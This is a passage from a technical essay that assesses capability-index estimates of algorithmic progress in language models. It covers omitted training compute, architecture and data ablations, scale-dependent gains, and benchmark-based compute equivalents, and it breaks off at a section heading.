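Writing a token, like reading one, takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training on it. If N_g is the size of the generator and a share s of the training tokens is synthetic, the generation adds

s × N_g / (3N)

to the new model's training compute, where N is its own size. With a generator ten times as large and a tenth of the tokens synthetic, it adds a third. Using each generated token several times lowers the figure, and discarding bad samples raises it.

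The best published example of omitted compute is Microsoft's phi-4, which was trained on text written by GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took compute equal to about 25 per cent of phi-4's pre-training budget, and calls the model a relatively extreme example. Counting that compute lowers the implied efficiency gain by a factor of 1.25, which is small compared with the errors from the slope. Counting GPT-4o's training compute as well would lower the gain much further, and there is again a choice between counting none, a share or all of it.

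Generating post-training data usually takes a trivial amount of compute. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a model with 22 billion active parameters answered each candidate problem 16 times, and Alibaba discarded the problems the model never solved. About 30,000 remained, so the model generated at least 480,000 answers. At 10,000 tokens each, they took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.004 per cent of the pre-training compute of Qwen3-235B-A22B. Even if Alibaba had discarded nine problems out of ten, the share would be 0.04 per cent.

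Pre-training uses much larger quantities of synthetic data. Generating a trillion tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train Qwen3-30B-A3B. Outsiders can't estimate this compute when developers publish only a total token count, but they could if developers also published the number of synthetic tokens and the size of the generator.

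### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The usual 6ND estimate, when calculated from pre-training tokens, leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This made little difference when post-training was a few per cent of total compute, but reasoning models use more. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model, V3. Adding a fifth to V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives 4.0 × 10²⁴, the same as Epoch AI's total for R1.

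That extra fifth of compute raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 per cent. Qwen3-235B-A22B went from 70.1 to 85.1 on the same test in 170 training steps with a set of 3,995 problems, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Leaving out R1-Zero's reinforcement learning inflates E/F by a factor of 1.2, and leaving out even a stage as large as pre-training would inflate it by only 2, so counting the missing operations corrects only a small part of the apparent gain. The rest reflects a real difference between the stages. An operation spent on reasoning training can raise benchmark scores far more than another operation of pre-training, so a single slope k fitted to pre-training can't describe both.

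Even good disclosures can be hard to convert into a compute total. *Glasseek* (2026) reports 240 GPU hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning to turn Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B into a research agent that searches for information. If the chips performed like H100s at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, that is 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 0.13 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the base model, assuming 36 trillion tokens. The true total is probably lower, because chips often sit idle during reinforcement learning while slow answers or searches finish.

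A small academic run is weak evidence about training at the largest laboratories. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and it expected that this stage could soon take most of the training compute in leading models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page attributes GPT-5's training budget being smaller than GPT-4.5's to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. For such models, a total based on parameters and pre-training tokens could miss half the compute or more. The usual totals also omit the compute used by reward models, which grade the model's attempts during training.

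### Compute spent on answers

Reasoning models also do better because they write long chains of intermediate steps before answering. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match the first reasoning models. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark results and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score, and divided it by the compute of that model's non-reasoning counterpart. For o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-4o, its likely base, the ratio on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Across GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME, their estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10.

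The index gives similar figures. In Ho and colleagues' scores, o1 at its high setting leads GPT-4o by 0.51 capability units. That gap converts to 21 times the compute at the mean slope, or between 13 and 70 times at the slopes of individual Llama families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.25 units, or 4.4 times the compute. Ho and Berg thought the reasoning models took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their counterparts, so nearly all of each ratio would be counted as efficiency. Agreement to within a factor of about two is mildly encouraging, but the index includes the same three benchmarks, and neither company has confirmed that the models in each pair share a base.

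The tenfold gain combines the effects of better training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, so the two effects can be roughly separated. Ho and Berg found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the two factors multiply, each accounts for a gain of about 3.2 times. Switching on extended thinking therefore raises the compute equivalent about threefold without changing the training total.

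Even the half credited to training includes some effect from longer answers. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning it on multiplied the output by another 10 to 20. The gain also depends on the benchmark. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. However, the curve fitted to the GPT models is too steep, as in the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, which biases the estimated gain downward.

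Turning reasoning on or off also changes a model's AAII score without changing its training compute. On the version of the index that Scher used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored just under 50 with reasoning and about 41 without. Only the reasoning score passes the 45-point threshold, at which the model appeared to match Grok 3 with a tenth of the compute.

Adding the answering compute to the training total would not fix this, because the total would barely change. Qwen3-30B-A3B used roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to write 60 million tokens on the AAII benchmarks, about a two-millionth of its training compute, yet its long answers clearly affect the score. Researchers would do better to compare models at the same answering budget, or to fit a separate slope for answering compute. The ECI does neither, since it takes each model's best result across settings.

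*The Price of Progress* (2025) records what it cost to run each benchmark. The price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models, but much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Prices also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, so they can't replace a count of operations. A record of how many tokens each model generated on each benchmark would be more useful. Analysts could use it to remove scores that depend on very long answers before converting the rest into training compute.

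## Ablations of architecture and training method

Even with complete compute totals, testing the index across different recipes requires measuring the gain from better methods separately, ideally with ablations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2014 and 2023 better methods improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. Most ablations so far have tried to explain that estimate. They account for most of the gain at large scale, but only by extrapolating a long way from very small models.

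### Where the 22,000 comes from

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from the usual scaling law, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and training tokens D rise. They then let both become more effective over time:

N_eff = N exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year, and α′ and β′ the yearly rates of improvement. Compute is proportional to N times D, so effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′.

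In their preferred version of this model, the required compute halves every 8.4 months. The ten best versions together give a halving time of 7.8 months, which produces the 22,000 figure over about 9.4 years. Over the same period, a halving time of 8.4 months would give about 11,000, and its 95 per cent interval would run from about 230 to about 34 million. They call the extrapolation naive and note that they never directly observe a gain as large as 10,000 in their data.

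The estimate is based on loss on Wikipedia articles and an old newspaper corpus, so it does not translate directly into capability-index scores. Most of the models are also far too weak to score meaningfully on such an index. Even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model scores at about chance level on MMLU, and the models in the experiments below are at least a hundred times smaller.

A gain measured on loss still carries over to an index if the index score depends only on loss and the same curve relates the two for both recipes. Two models with equal loss then have equal scores, so the compute ratio between them is the same on either measure, whatever the curve's shape. The slope k does not carry over, because it depends on that shape. The condition is plausible for a new activation function. It probably fails for new training data. It probably also fails for a change that mainly helps with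 long texts, because average loss on short passages barely reflects the benefit.

### Single changes and joint changes

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency to individual innovations. Most of their tests involve the Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one. They changed one component at a time in a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, retuned the learning rate, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

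| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler normalisation) | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

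They also built a "Retro" Transformer that combined the older activation, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Against a pre-Transformer network, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain 7.9-fold. This second comparison adds little independent evidence, since it is essentially the first with both gains multiplied by about six.

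Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that components depend on one another. An old part performs worse in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for, so reverting to it alone exaggerates the importance of the change. This could easily make a test of the index misleading. If the index implied a gain of 1.33 for these changes and an analyst compared it with the product of published ablations, the error factor would be 0.37 even if the index were exactly right.

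The strength of the interaction is unclear. The 1.33 comes from lines fitted across several model sizes, but individual training runs give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found almost no interaction in a separate set of experiments, reported in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They trained GPT-2 variants with about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and measured each gain by how many steps a variant took to reach the baseline's final loss. The products in the table are calculated from their single gains.

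| Change | Gain at about 50M | Gain at about 110M |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Product of the single gains | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The joint gain is within about 6 per cent of the product at both sizes. FlashAttention provides a rough check on the noise, because it does the same calculation in an order that suits the chip and so should have a gain of exactly 1. Its measured gain was 1.06 in the smaller model and 1.00 in the larger.

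Sanderson and colleagues classify normalisation and rotary encoding as "compute-independent", meaning they help about equally at any scale. Yet their joint gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend continued, the gain would soon disappear, which is hard to reconcile with developers' wide use of these methods in much larger models. Multi-query and sparse attention, which make attention more efficient by sharing or skipping parts of it, had higher gains at the larger size, but these never rose above 1.

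Two model sizes can't establish a trend. The gains are also sensitive to small differences in loss, which become large differences in steps because loss falls slowly late in training. Two of the published gains conflict with the method. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, so their gains should be at least 1 by definition, but the published figures are 0.93 and 0.96.

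### When the gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger effect when they compared architectures. Before the Transformer, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The team trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They then fitted a power law to the best loss at each compute budget:

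L − e = A F^(−α)

L is the loss, e is the part of the loss that no model can remove (1.9 here), F is the training compute, and A and α are the constants that describe a recipe. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Let A₀ and α₀ describe the old recipe, and A₁ and α₁ the new one. If the new recipe uses compute F, the old one needs some larger amount F′ to reach the same loss, so A₀F′^(−α₀) = A₁F^(−α₁). Solving for the gain gives

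F′/F = (A₀/A₁)^(1/α₀) × F^(α₁/α₀ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain does not depend on F. For the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the last exponent is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4, so no single multiplier can describe the change from one recipe to the other.

The measured gaps follow this pattern. The LSTM needs 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times to reach a loss 2.5 above it. According to the fitted line, the Transformer's own compute rises about 27-fold between those two targets, and 27 to the power 0.39 is 3.6, which accounts for the increase in the gap. But the 29-fold figure seems to involve some extrapolation, because the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the LSTM line reaches the harder target only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

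The same algebra applies to a capability index. If the old recipe follows C = k₀ ln F + b₀ and the new one C = k₁ ln F + b₁, equal scores require

F′/F = exp((b₁ − b₀)/k₀) × F^(k₁/k₀ − 1)

The compute equivalent is still well defined, because it depends only on the slope of the reference recipe. But nobody outside OpenAI can measure that slope for GPT-4, and using LLaMA's instead assumes that the two recipes scale alike. The ratio of compute equivalent to actual compute also now depends on scale as well as on the recipe, so a gain measured by ablation on a small model isn't comparable with an index score for a large one.

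If the Llama slopes, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, reflect differences between the recipes, then Llama 3.1's recipe loses about 60 per cent of its efficiency relative to Llama 2's with every tenfold increase in compute. Meta seems unlikely to have chosen such a recipe for its largest run. The lower slope is easier to explain if index scores rise more slowly near the top of the scale for every recipe.

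### The choice of reference recipe

Scale dependence can also make progress seem to continue after developers stop inventing new methods. If they kept using the same mixture-of-experts Transformer recipe and only increased its training compute by the historical 4.1-fold a year, its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, while its gain over a dense Transformer would stay at twofold.

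Both rates are correct. The first measures how much compute the Transformer saves over LSTMs at today's budgets, while the second measures how much the recipe has improved since the dense Transformer. The second is more useful for judging current research. An index has the same ambiguity, since the compute equivalent of GPT-5 depends on whether the reference is GPT-4's recipe or GPT-2's. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats the influence of scale-dependent methods as weak evidence against extrapolating from past algorithmic progress.

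A reply to a related post questions whether this explains the 2024 estimate. After 2018, that dataset contains models from different years at many compute scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones at the same compute, the regression should have found no progress over time. But date and compute rose together, so their effects are hard to separate, and selection bias makes this harder. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents change over time. These fitted about as well as the preferred model, so the data are consistent with scale dependence but don't require it.

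Their test without any Transformers was potentially more informative, because older architectures on their own should show much less progress if the switch from LSTMs explains most of what was measured. The central estimate was a halving every 8.8 months, almost the same as for the full dataset, but the interval was so wide that it included no progress at all.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other scale-dependent change in the study is how compute is divided between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. Under their rule, a model given ten times the compute would be about 5.4 times larger and train on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020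 rule to small models, a parameter count that left out the word-embedding table, and a learning-rate warm-up of fixed length.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much extra compute Kaplan's older rule requires, without training any models. They assume DeepMind's fitted scaling law is correct, find the loss of a model built by Kaplan's rule with a given compute budget, and calculate how much compute a model with the best balance of parameters and tokens would need to match it. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the best balance under DeepMind's law would be about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A balanced model could reach the same loss as the Kaplan model with 3.7 times less compute.

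By their formula, the gain is almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²¹, 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. This gain depends on scale for a different reason than the gain from switching to Transformers does. The architecture scales as before, but the older rule moves further from the right balance as budgets grow. This helps explain why the error went unnoticed, since it made very little difference at the scales where Kaplan's team worked.

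But developers did not follow the rule that closely. At GPT-3's budget, the rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion and 300 billion. Under DeepMind's law, rebalancing parameters and tokens from the values OpenAI used reduces the compute needed by about 3-fold, while the formula gives 11-fold. For Google's larger PaLM, the figures are about 3.6-fold and 26-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had already estimated about 4-fold at PaLM's scale. Published parameter and token counts are therefore a better guide than the rule for comparing real models, such as Gopher and Chinchilla.

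### Adding up to 3,360

At small scale, the known changes multiply to about 76, which is about 290 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues get this product by multiplying the measured 7.9 by literature estimates of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers.

They then extend the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The total there, without the uncertain gains from data and tokenizers, has three parts:

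- a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule
- a 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing parameters and tokens
- a gain of about 2.6-fold from mixture of experts and the smaller changes

Multiplied together, the parts give a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360 on a logarithmic scale. If Kaplan's rule exaggerates what developers did, only the split between the first two parts changes, because their product is the Retro Transformer's lead over the LSTM, which comes from the fitted lines.

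The unexplained factor of 6.5 is too small to mean much, because the total is so uncertain. Raising or lowering the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent, while keeping the lines fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total between 485 and 35,860. The estimate for mixture of experts is also uncertain. Sanderson and colleagues put it at 7 to 11, but the upper figure comes from the chip hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800 and reduce the unexplained factor to 1.9.

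The total has also changed between versions of the study. Epoch AI's newsletter used an earlier version that gave more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Extending the current total to the same compute gives about 7,000.

A larger problem is that the two studies disagree about the Transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate its gain over other architectures at 6.6-fold (interval 3.2 to 28.2) for a budget of 10²² FLOP. The other study's 352-fold gain, at nearly the same budget, is far outside that interval. The model of Ho and colleagues assumes that the Transformer reduces loss by a fixed proportion, so it may attribute a widening advantage to the passage of time. That would reconcile the two studies, but it is an interpretation that their similar totals don't establish.

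### How far the small experiments reach

In its newsletter, Epoch AI criticises the earlier version for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude, especially since scale dependence might change with scale. The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. The fitted constants reproduce the published total only if the Transformer's budget is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Without the twofold gain from mixture of experts, an LSTM would then need about 1,700 times that budget, or roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas the largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

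Gundlach and colleagues treat the modern and Retro Transformers as scaling alike because their exponents differ by only 0.004. But over six orders of magnitude, that difference would nearly double the gain from the modern components.

The LSTM may not be a good guide to larger LSTMs. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, its word-embedding table takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer that processes the sequence. The largest Transformer has more than half of its parameters in its layers. A bigger LSTM would have a much larger share of its parameters in the recurrent layer, so its loss might not stay on the same line.

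Gundlach and colleagues checked some of their choices. A single-layer LSTM beat a two-layer one at every size they compared, and leaving out dropout, an older technique against overfitting, lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9 in a small model. They also tuned the learning rates of both architectures in the same way. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. The Transformer exponent agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 found in one earlier study, but the team found little literature on how LSTMs scale. Better settings for large LSTMs would reduce the gap between the architectures, and so would a stronger LSTM variant, since the baseline excludes later variants.

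Other choices may make the gap too small. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers have their clearest advantage on longer texts. Many benchmark questions are longer than that, so the Transformer could gain more on an index than it does on this loss.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) brings the comparison closer to current recipes by combining model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with training datasets from the same period. Its introduction, reprinted by OODA Loop under the same title, describes one open recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained at "a relatively small scale", so the study doesn't provide the missing large-scale test. As the title indicates, Patel and Han attribute most of the progress to data. Millidge (2025) had already argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*.

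Ablations on a fixed dataset can't detect progress from better data, and they leave out post-training. Both matter more for a capability index than for loss. Epoch AI adds that capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Methods that become more valuable only as compute grows can't explain that improvement, but better data could.

### What else counts as algorithmic progress

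In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues from these results that the core learning algorithm has improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction to Kaplan's rule. His figure combines up to 3-fold for mixture of experts, less than 1.5-fold for the components in the ablations and a guess of 2-fold for everything the ablations missed. He writes that he has no experience of training language models, so the figure is best read as an informed guess.

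Byrnes puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Methods for handling long texts are probably very important, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. Better data and reasoning training improve benchmark results without necessarily reducing loss. Optimisations for particular chips make training cheaper, but the savings are limited because a chip can't run at more than full capacity.

The first version of Byrnes's post allowed for up to a 20-fold gain from optimisations. A commenter argued for about 2-fold, based on utilisation, the share of the chips' maximum speed that large training runs achieve. Utilisation was 30 per cent for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46 per cent for PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 55 per cent for MegaScale in 2024, and 39 per cent for Llama 4 in 2025. The commenter disclosed that an AI model had written most of the reply, but the figures are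 specific enough to check, and Byrnes accepted the point. In the revised post, he describes much of the optimisation work as keeping utilisation from falling as clusters grow.

Hardware utilisation has no effect on compute equivalents when F is a count of operations, so a faster attention program such as FlashAttention can save a great deal of money and still have a compute-equivalent gain of 1. Utilisation matters when researchers infer F from chip time, as with gpt-oss-20b, whose estimate assumes 40 per cent utilisation. If the true utilisation was between 30 and 55 per cent, the compute estimate is off by a factor of less than 1.4.

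The same reply listed more than a dozen methods absent from the ablations, most of them from DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. One of them, the Muon optimizer, may alone provide a gain of about 2-fold. A member of Gundlach's team answered that both their study and the 2024 estimate stop in the first half of 2023, so these methods fall outside the period they tried to explain. That defence is fair, but the study is less useful here because converting index scores for GPT-5 or DeepSeek-V3 requires the gains from those later methods, which no ablation in this group measures.

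## Ablations of training data, and training on the test task

Architecture ablations mostly measure loss, so their gains can't be compared directly with gains in index scores. Experiments on training data come closer to a controlled test. Researchers keep the architecture, optimizer and compute the same, train models on different text corpora, and score them on benchmarks. Any difference in score comes from the data or from chance.

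### DataComp-LM

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides a testbed for such experiments. It has five scales, from 412 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters and 276 billion tokens, with a fixed training procedure at each. Its main measure, CORE, averages 22 tasks, and Extended averages all 53. Both rescale every task so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The paper's best corpus, DCLM-Baseline, consists of web pages that a simple classifier ranked in the top tenth.

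These scores can be converted to compute with CORE in place of an index. None of the conversions below appears in the paper. The natural reference is C4, an older corpus of filtered web text, because Li and colleagues trained on it at two scales:

1. With 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the C4 model scores 23.7. With 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, it scores 34.2.
2. The compute ratio is about 24, or 3.17 in natural logarithms, so the slope is 10.5/3.17, or 3.31 points per unit of ln F.
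3. At the smaller scale, the DCLM-Baseline model scores 31.1, which is 7.4 points above C4.
4. The gain is exp(7.4/3.31), or about 9.3.

C4 would therefore need about nine times the compute to match DCLM-Baseline at this scale. The score of 31.1 lies between C4's two scores, so the conversion requires no extrapolation. The same steps with Extended give 7.5 times, reasonably close to nine.

The C4 slope can also be tested on models trained on RefinedWeb, a more carefully filtered set of web pages. Their CORE score rises from 25.1 to 36.9 between the same two scales, which the C4 slope converts to 35 times the compute. The true ratio is 24, so the error factor is 1.5 on CORE, and it is 2.2 on Extended. These errors are smaller than most of those for the Llama families, although here the same team trained and tested every model.

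DCLM-Baseline is harder to judge because Li and colleagues report two results at the larger scale for nearly the same corpus. One run, from a comparison of filters, scores 41.0 on CORE, which implies a gain over C4 of 7.8. The other, in the final table, scores 44.1, which implies a gain of 20. The runs used different deduplication methods, but elsewhere in the paper the scores for those methods differ by only 0.2 points, so the cause is probably training settings or noise. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs.

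### One corpus, several gains

The final table also covers FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, at two token budgets. Doubling the tokens doubles the compute, so FineWeb-Edu's improvement gives d, the number of points a doubling of compute adds. If DCLM-Baseline leads by ΔS points at equal compute, its gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2^(ΔS/d).

| Measure | FineWeb-Edu, 138B and 276B tokens | DCLM-Baseline, 138B and 276B tokens | Gain at 138B | Gain at 276B |
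|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 38.7, 41.9 | 44.1, 48.9 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| MMLU | 26.3, 37.3 | 38.3, 50.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Extended | 22.1, 24.5 | 25.0, 31.8 | 2.3 | 8.2 |

Changing the corpus from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline alone gives gains of a factor of 2.1 to 8.2. The lower bound is firm because DCLM-Baseline beats FineWeb-Edu on all three measures even when FineWeb-Edu has twice the tokens. The larger figures depend on a slope fitted to two noisy points. If doubling the tokens added 4.2 points on CORE instead of 3.2, the gain at 138 billion tokens would fall from 3.2 to 2.4.

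The FineWeb-Edu model's lead in points is largest on MMLU, but that lead converts into the smallest gain in compute. The model scores only just above chance on MMLU, and scores in that range rise quickly with compute, so a 12-point lead is equivalent to little more than one doubling of compute.

The gains from smaller changes to the data vary as much between CORE and Extended. Common Crawl, the web archive behind most of these corpora, supplies its own plain-text version of each page. Extracting the text with a better program, trafilatura, adds 3.8 points on CORE but only 0.3 on Extended. At C4's slopes, these gains are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.1 and 1.2.

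The gains also depend on what else is in the corpus. Adding Wikipedia, books and other curated sources to C4 raises CORE by 2.2 points, equivalent to about 1.9 times the compute, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowers it by 1.2 points, equivalent to losing about 30 per cent of the compute. Multiplying separately published data gains would therefore be as unreliable as multiplying gains from single architecture changes.

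*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports a roughly fivefold compute gain on MMLU without any change to the corpus. The models looked up passages from standard pre-training datasets while answering. If an index scored such a model with retrieval switched on, the fivefold gain would look like an improvement in the training recipe.

### The 6.6-fold claim

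In DataComp-LM's best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter model performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less training compute. The ratio matches the training budgets, which are 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the DataComp-LM model (6.9 billion parameters and 2.6 trillion tokens) and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3 8B. Its scores are close to Llama 3 8B's, with 57.1 against 57.6 on CORE, 45.4 against 46.3 on Extended and 63.7 against 66.2 on MMLU.

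This comparison varies more than the training data, because Meta used its own architecture, tokenizer and training settings. For this run, Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics to the corpus, trained two final stages on text that was 30 per cent mathematical, and averaged the resulting models.

Meta also used training compute inefficiently by training a small model for so long, and DeepMind's scaling law gives a rough estimate of the effect. A model with the DataComp-LM model's ratio of tokens to parameters could reach Llama 3 8B's loss with about 4 times the DataComp-LM model's compute, or about 2.6 times with Epoch AI's refitted constants, rather than the 6.6 times that Meta used. Better data and the rest of the recipe would then account for a factor of 2.6 to 4, and Meta's choice of model size would account for the remainder.

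An earlier comparison in the paper uses a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline alone, with a seventh of the compute of Llama 2 7B. The model scores about the same as Llama 2 7B on CORE (48.9 against 49.2), higher on MMLU (50.8 against 45.8) and lower on Extended (31.8 against 34.1). The compute gain is therefore about 7 times when measured by CORE, more than 7 by MMLU and less than 7 by Extended.

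### Whether a data gain holds at other scales

If a better corpus saved the same multiple of compute at every scale, the score curves of two corpora would never cross. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) collected the best data for checking this in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with 100 tokens per parameter. They used three random seeds, but completed all three runs only for the largest models. The score was the average of ten multiple-choice tests.

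The ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion for about 80 per cent of pairs. The small runs took only about 2 per cent of the compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. DataComp-LM similarly found that, for ten data-curation methods, scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 412 million and 0.98 with those at 3 billion.

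The remaining 20 per cent could be noise or real crossings. Magnusson and colleagues observed frequent crossings but found them hard to distinguish from random variation. Where two curves cross, the corpus that is better at one scale is worse at another, and the gain changes from above 1 to below 1. Eight methods of fitting curves across several sizes predicted the winners no better than the simple ranking. This casts doubt on compute equivalents, which depend on such curves.

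For some corpora in the repeated runs, scores on most tasks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points at 1 billion parameters. At the C4 slope, a 2-point error would change a calculated gain by a factor of 1.8. Averaging over many tasks reduces the noise, but a gain calculated from one run on one benchmark could easily be wrong by that much.

Some benchmarks carry almost no information at these sizes. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers, predictions of which corpus is better beat guessing only near the end of the largest runs. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, results from small models can predict the better corpus with five orders of magnitude less compute than the largest runs. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions for code by recording the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of whether it answered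 correctly. An index for weak models could use the same measure to separate models that all score at chance.

Researchers could use DataDecide to run a small version of the missing end-to-end test. All its models are public, their training compute is known, and at least six of its ten benchmarks also count towards Ho and colleagues' capability scores. Researchers could fit the index equation to these results, estimate k from 24 of the corpora and predict the compute ratios for the 25th. The result would apply only to small models, but it would cover far more recipes than the three Llama families do.

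### Data choices in open models

Reports on open models describe many data experiments, though often these were designed to improve particular skills rather than to measure a general gain. *OLMoE* (2024), a report on an open mixture-of-experts model, compares its data mix with the older Dolma 1.7 under otherwise equal conditions. The new mix contains DCLM-Baseline and does better on all three reported benchmarks, especially MMLU. The report attributes this to the experiments used to create DCLM-Baseline, which targeted MMLU and other benchmarks. It also warns that training loss can't rank the corpora, because a lower loss on one may only mean that its text is easier to predict.

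Developers make more targeted choices in midtraining, a short stage on selected text after the main pre-training. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the midtraining mix for OLMo 2 includes mathematics, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model is an average of three midtraining runs on 50 billion tokens each, which together add about 4 per cent to its pre-training compute.

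For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes quick experiments that test datasets for "targeted boosts across capabilities", then trials of the whole data mix and the removal of test questions. Selecting data this way will probably raise benchmark scores more than general ability, even if the training data contains no test questions.

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an almost ideal experiment for testing an index. Three versions of a model share the same pre-training and midtraining settings and differ only in a few science and reasoning datasets, with token counts within about 4 per cent of one another. An index with many mathematics and science tests could show a sizeable gain between the versions, though hardly anything but the data changed. A model made by averaging the three outperforms each of them, but producing it takes the compute of all three midtraining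 runs, which a total for a single run would understate.

### Training on the test task

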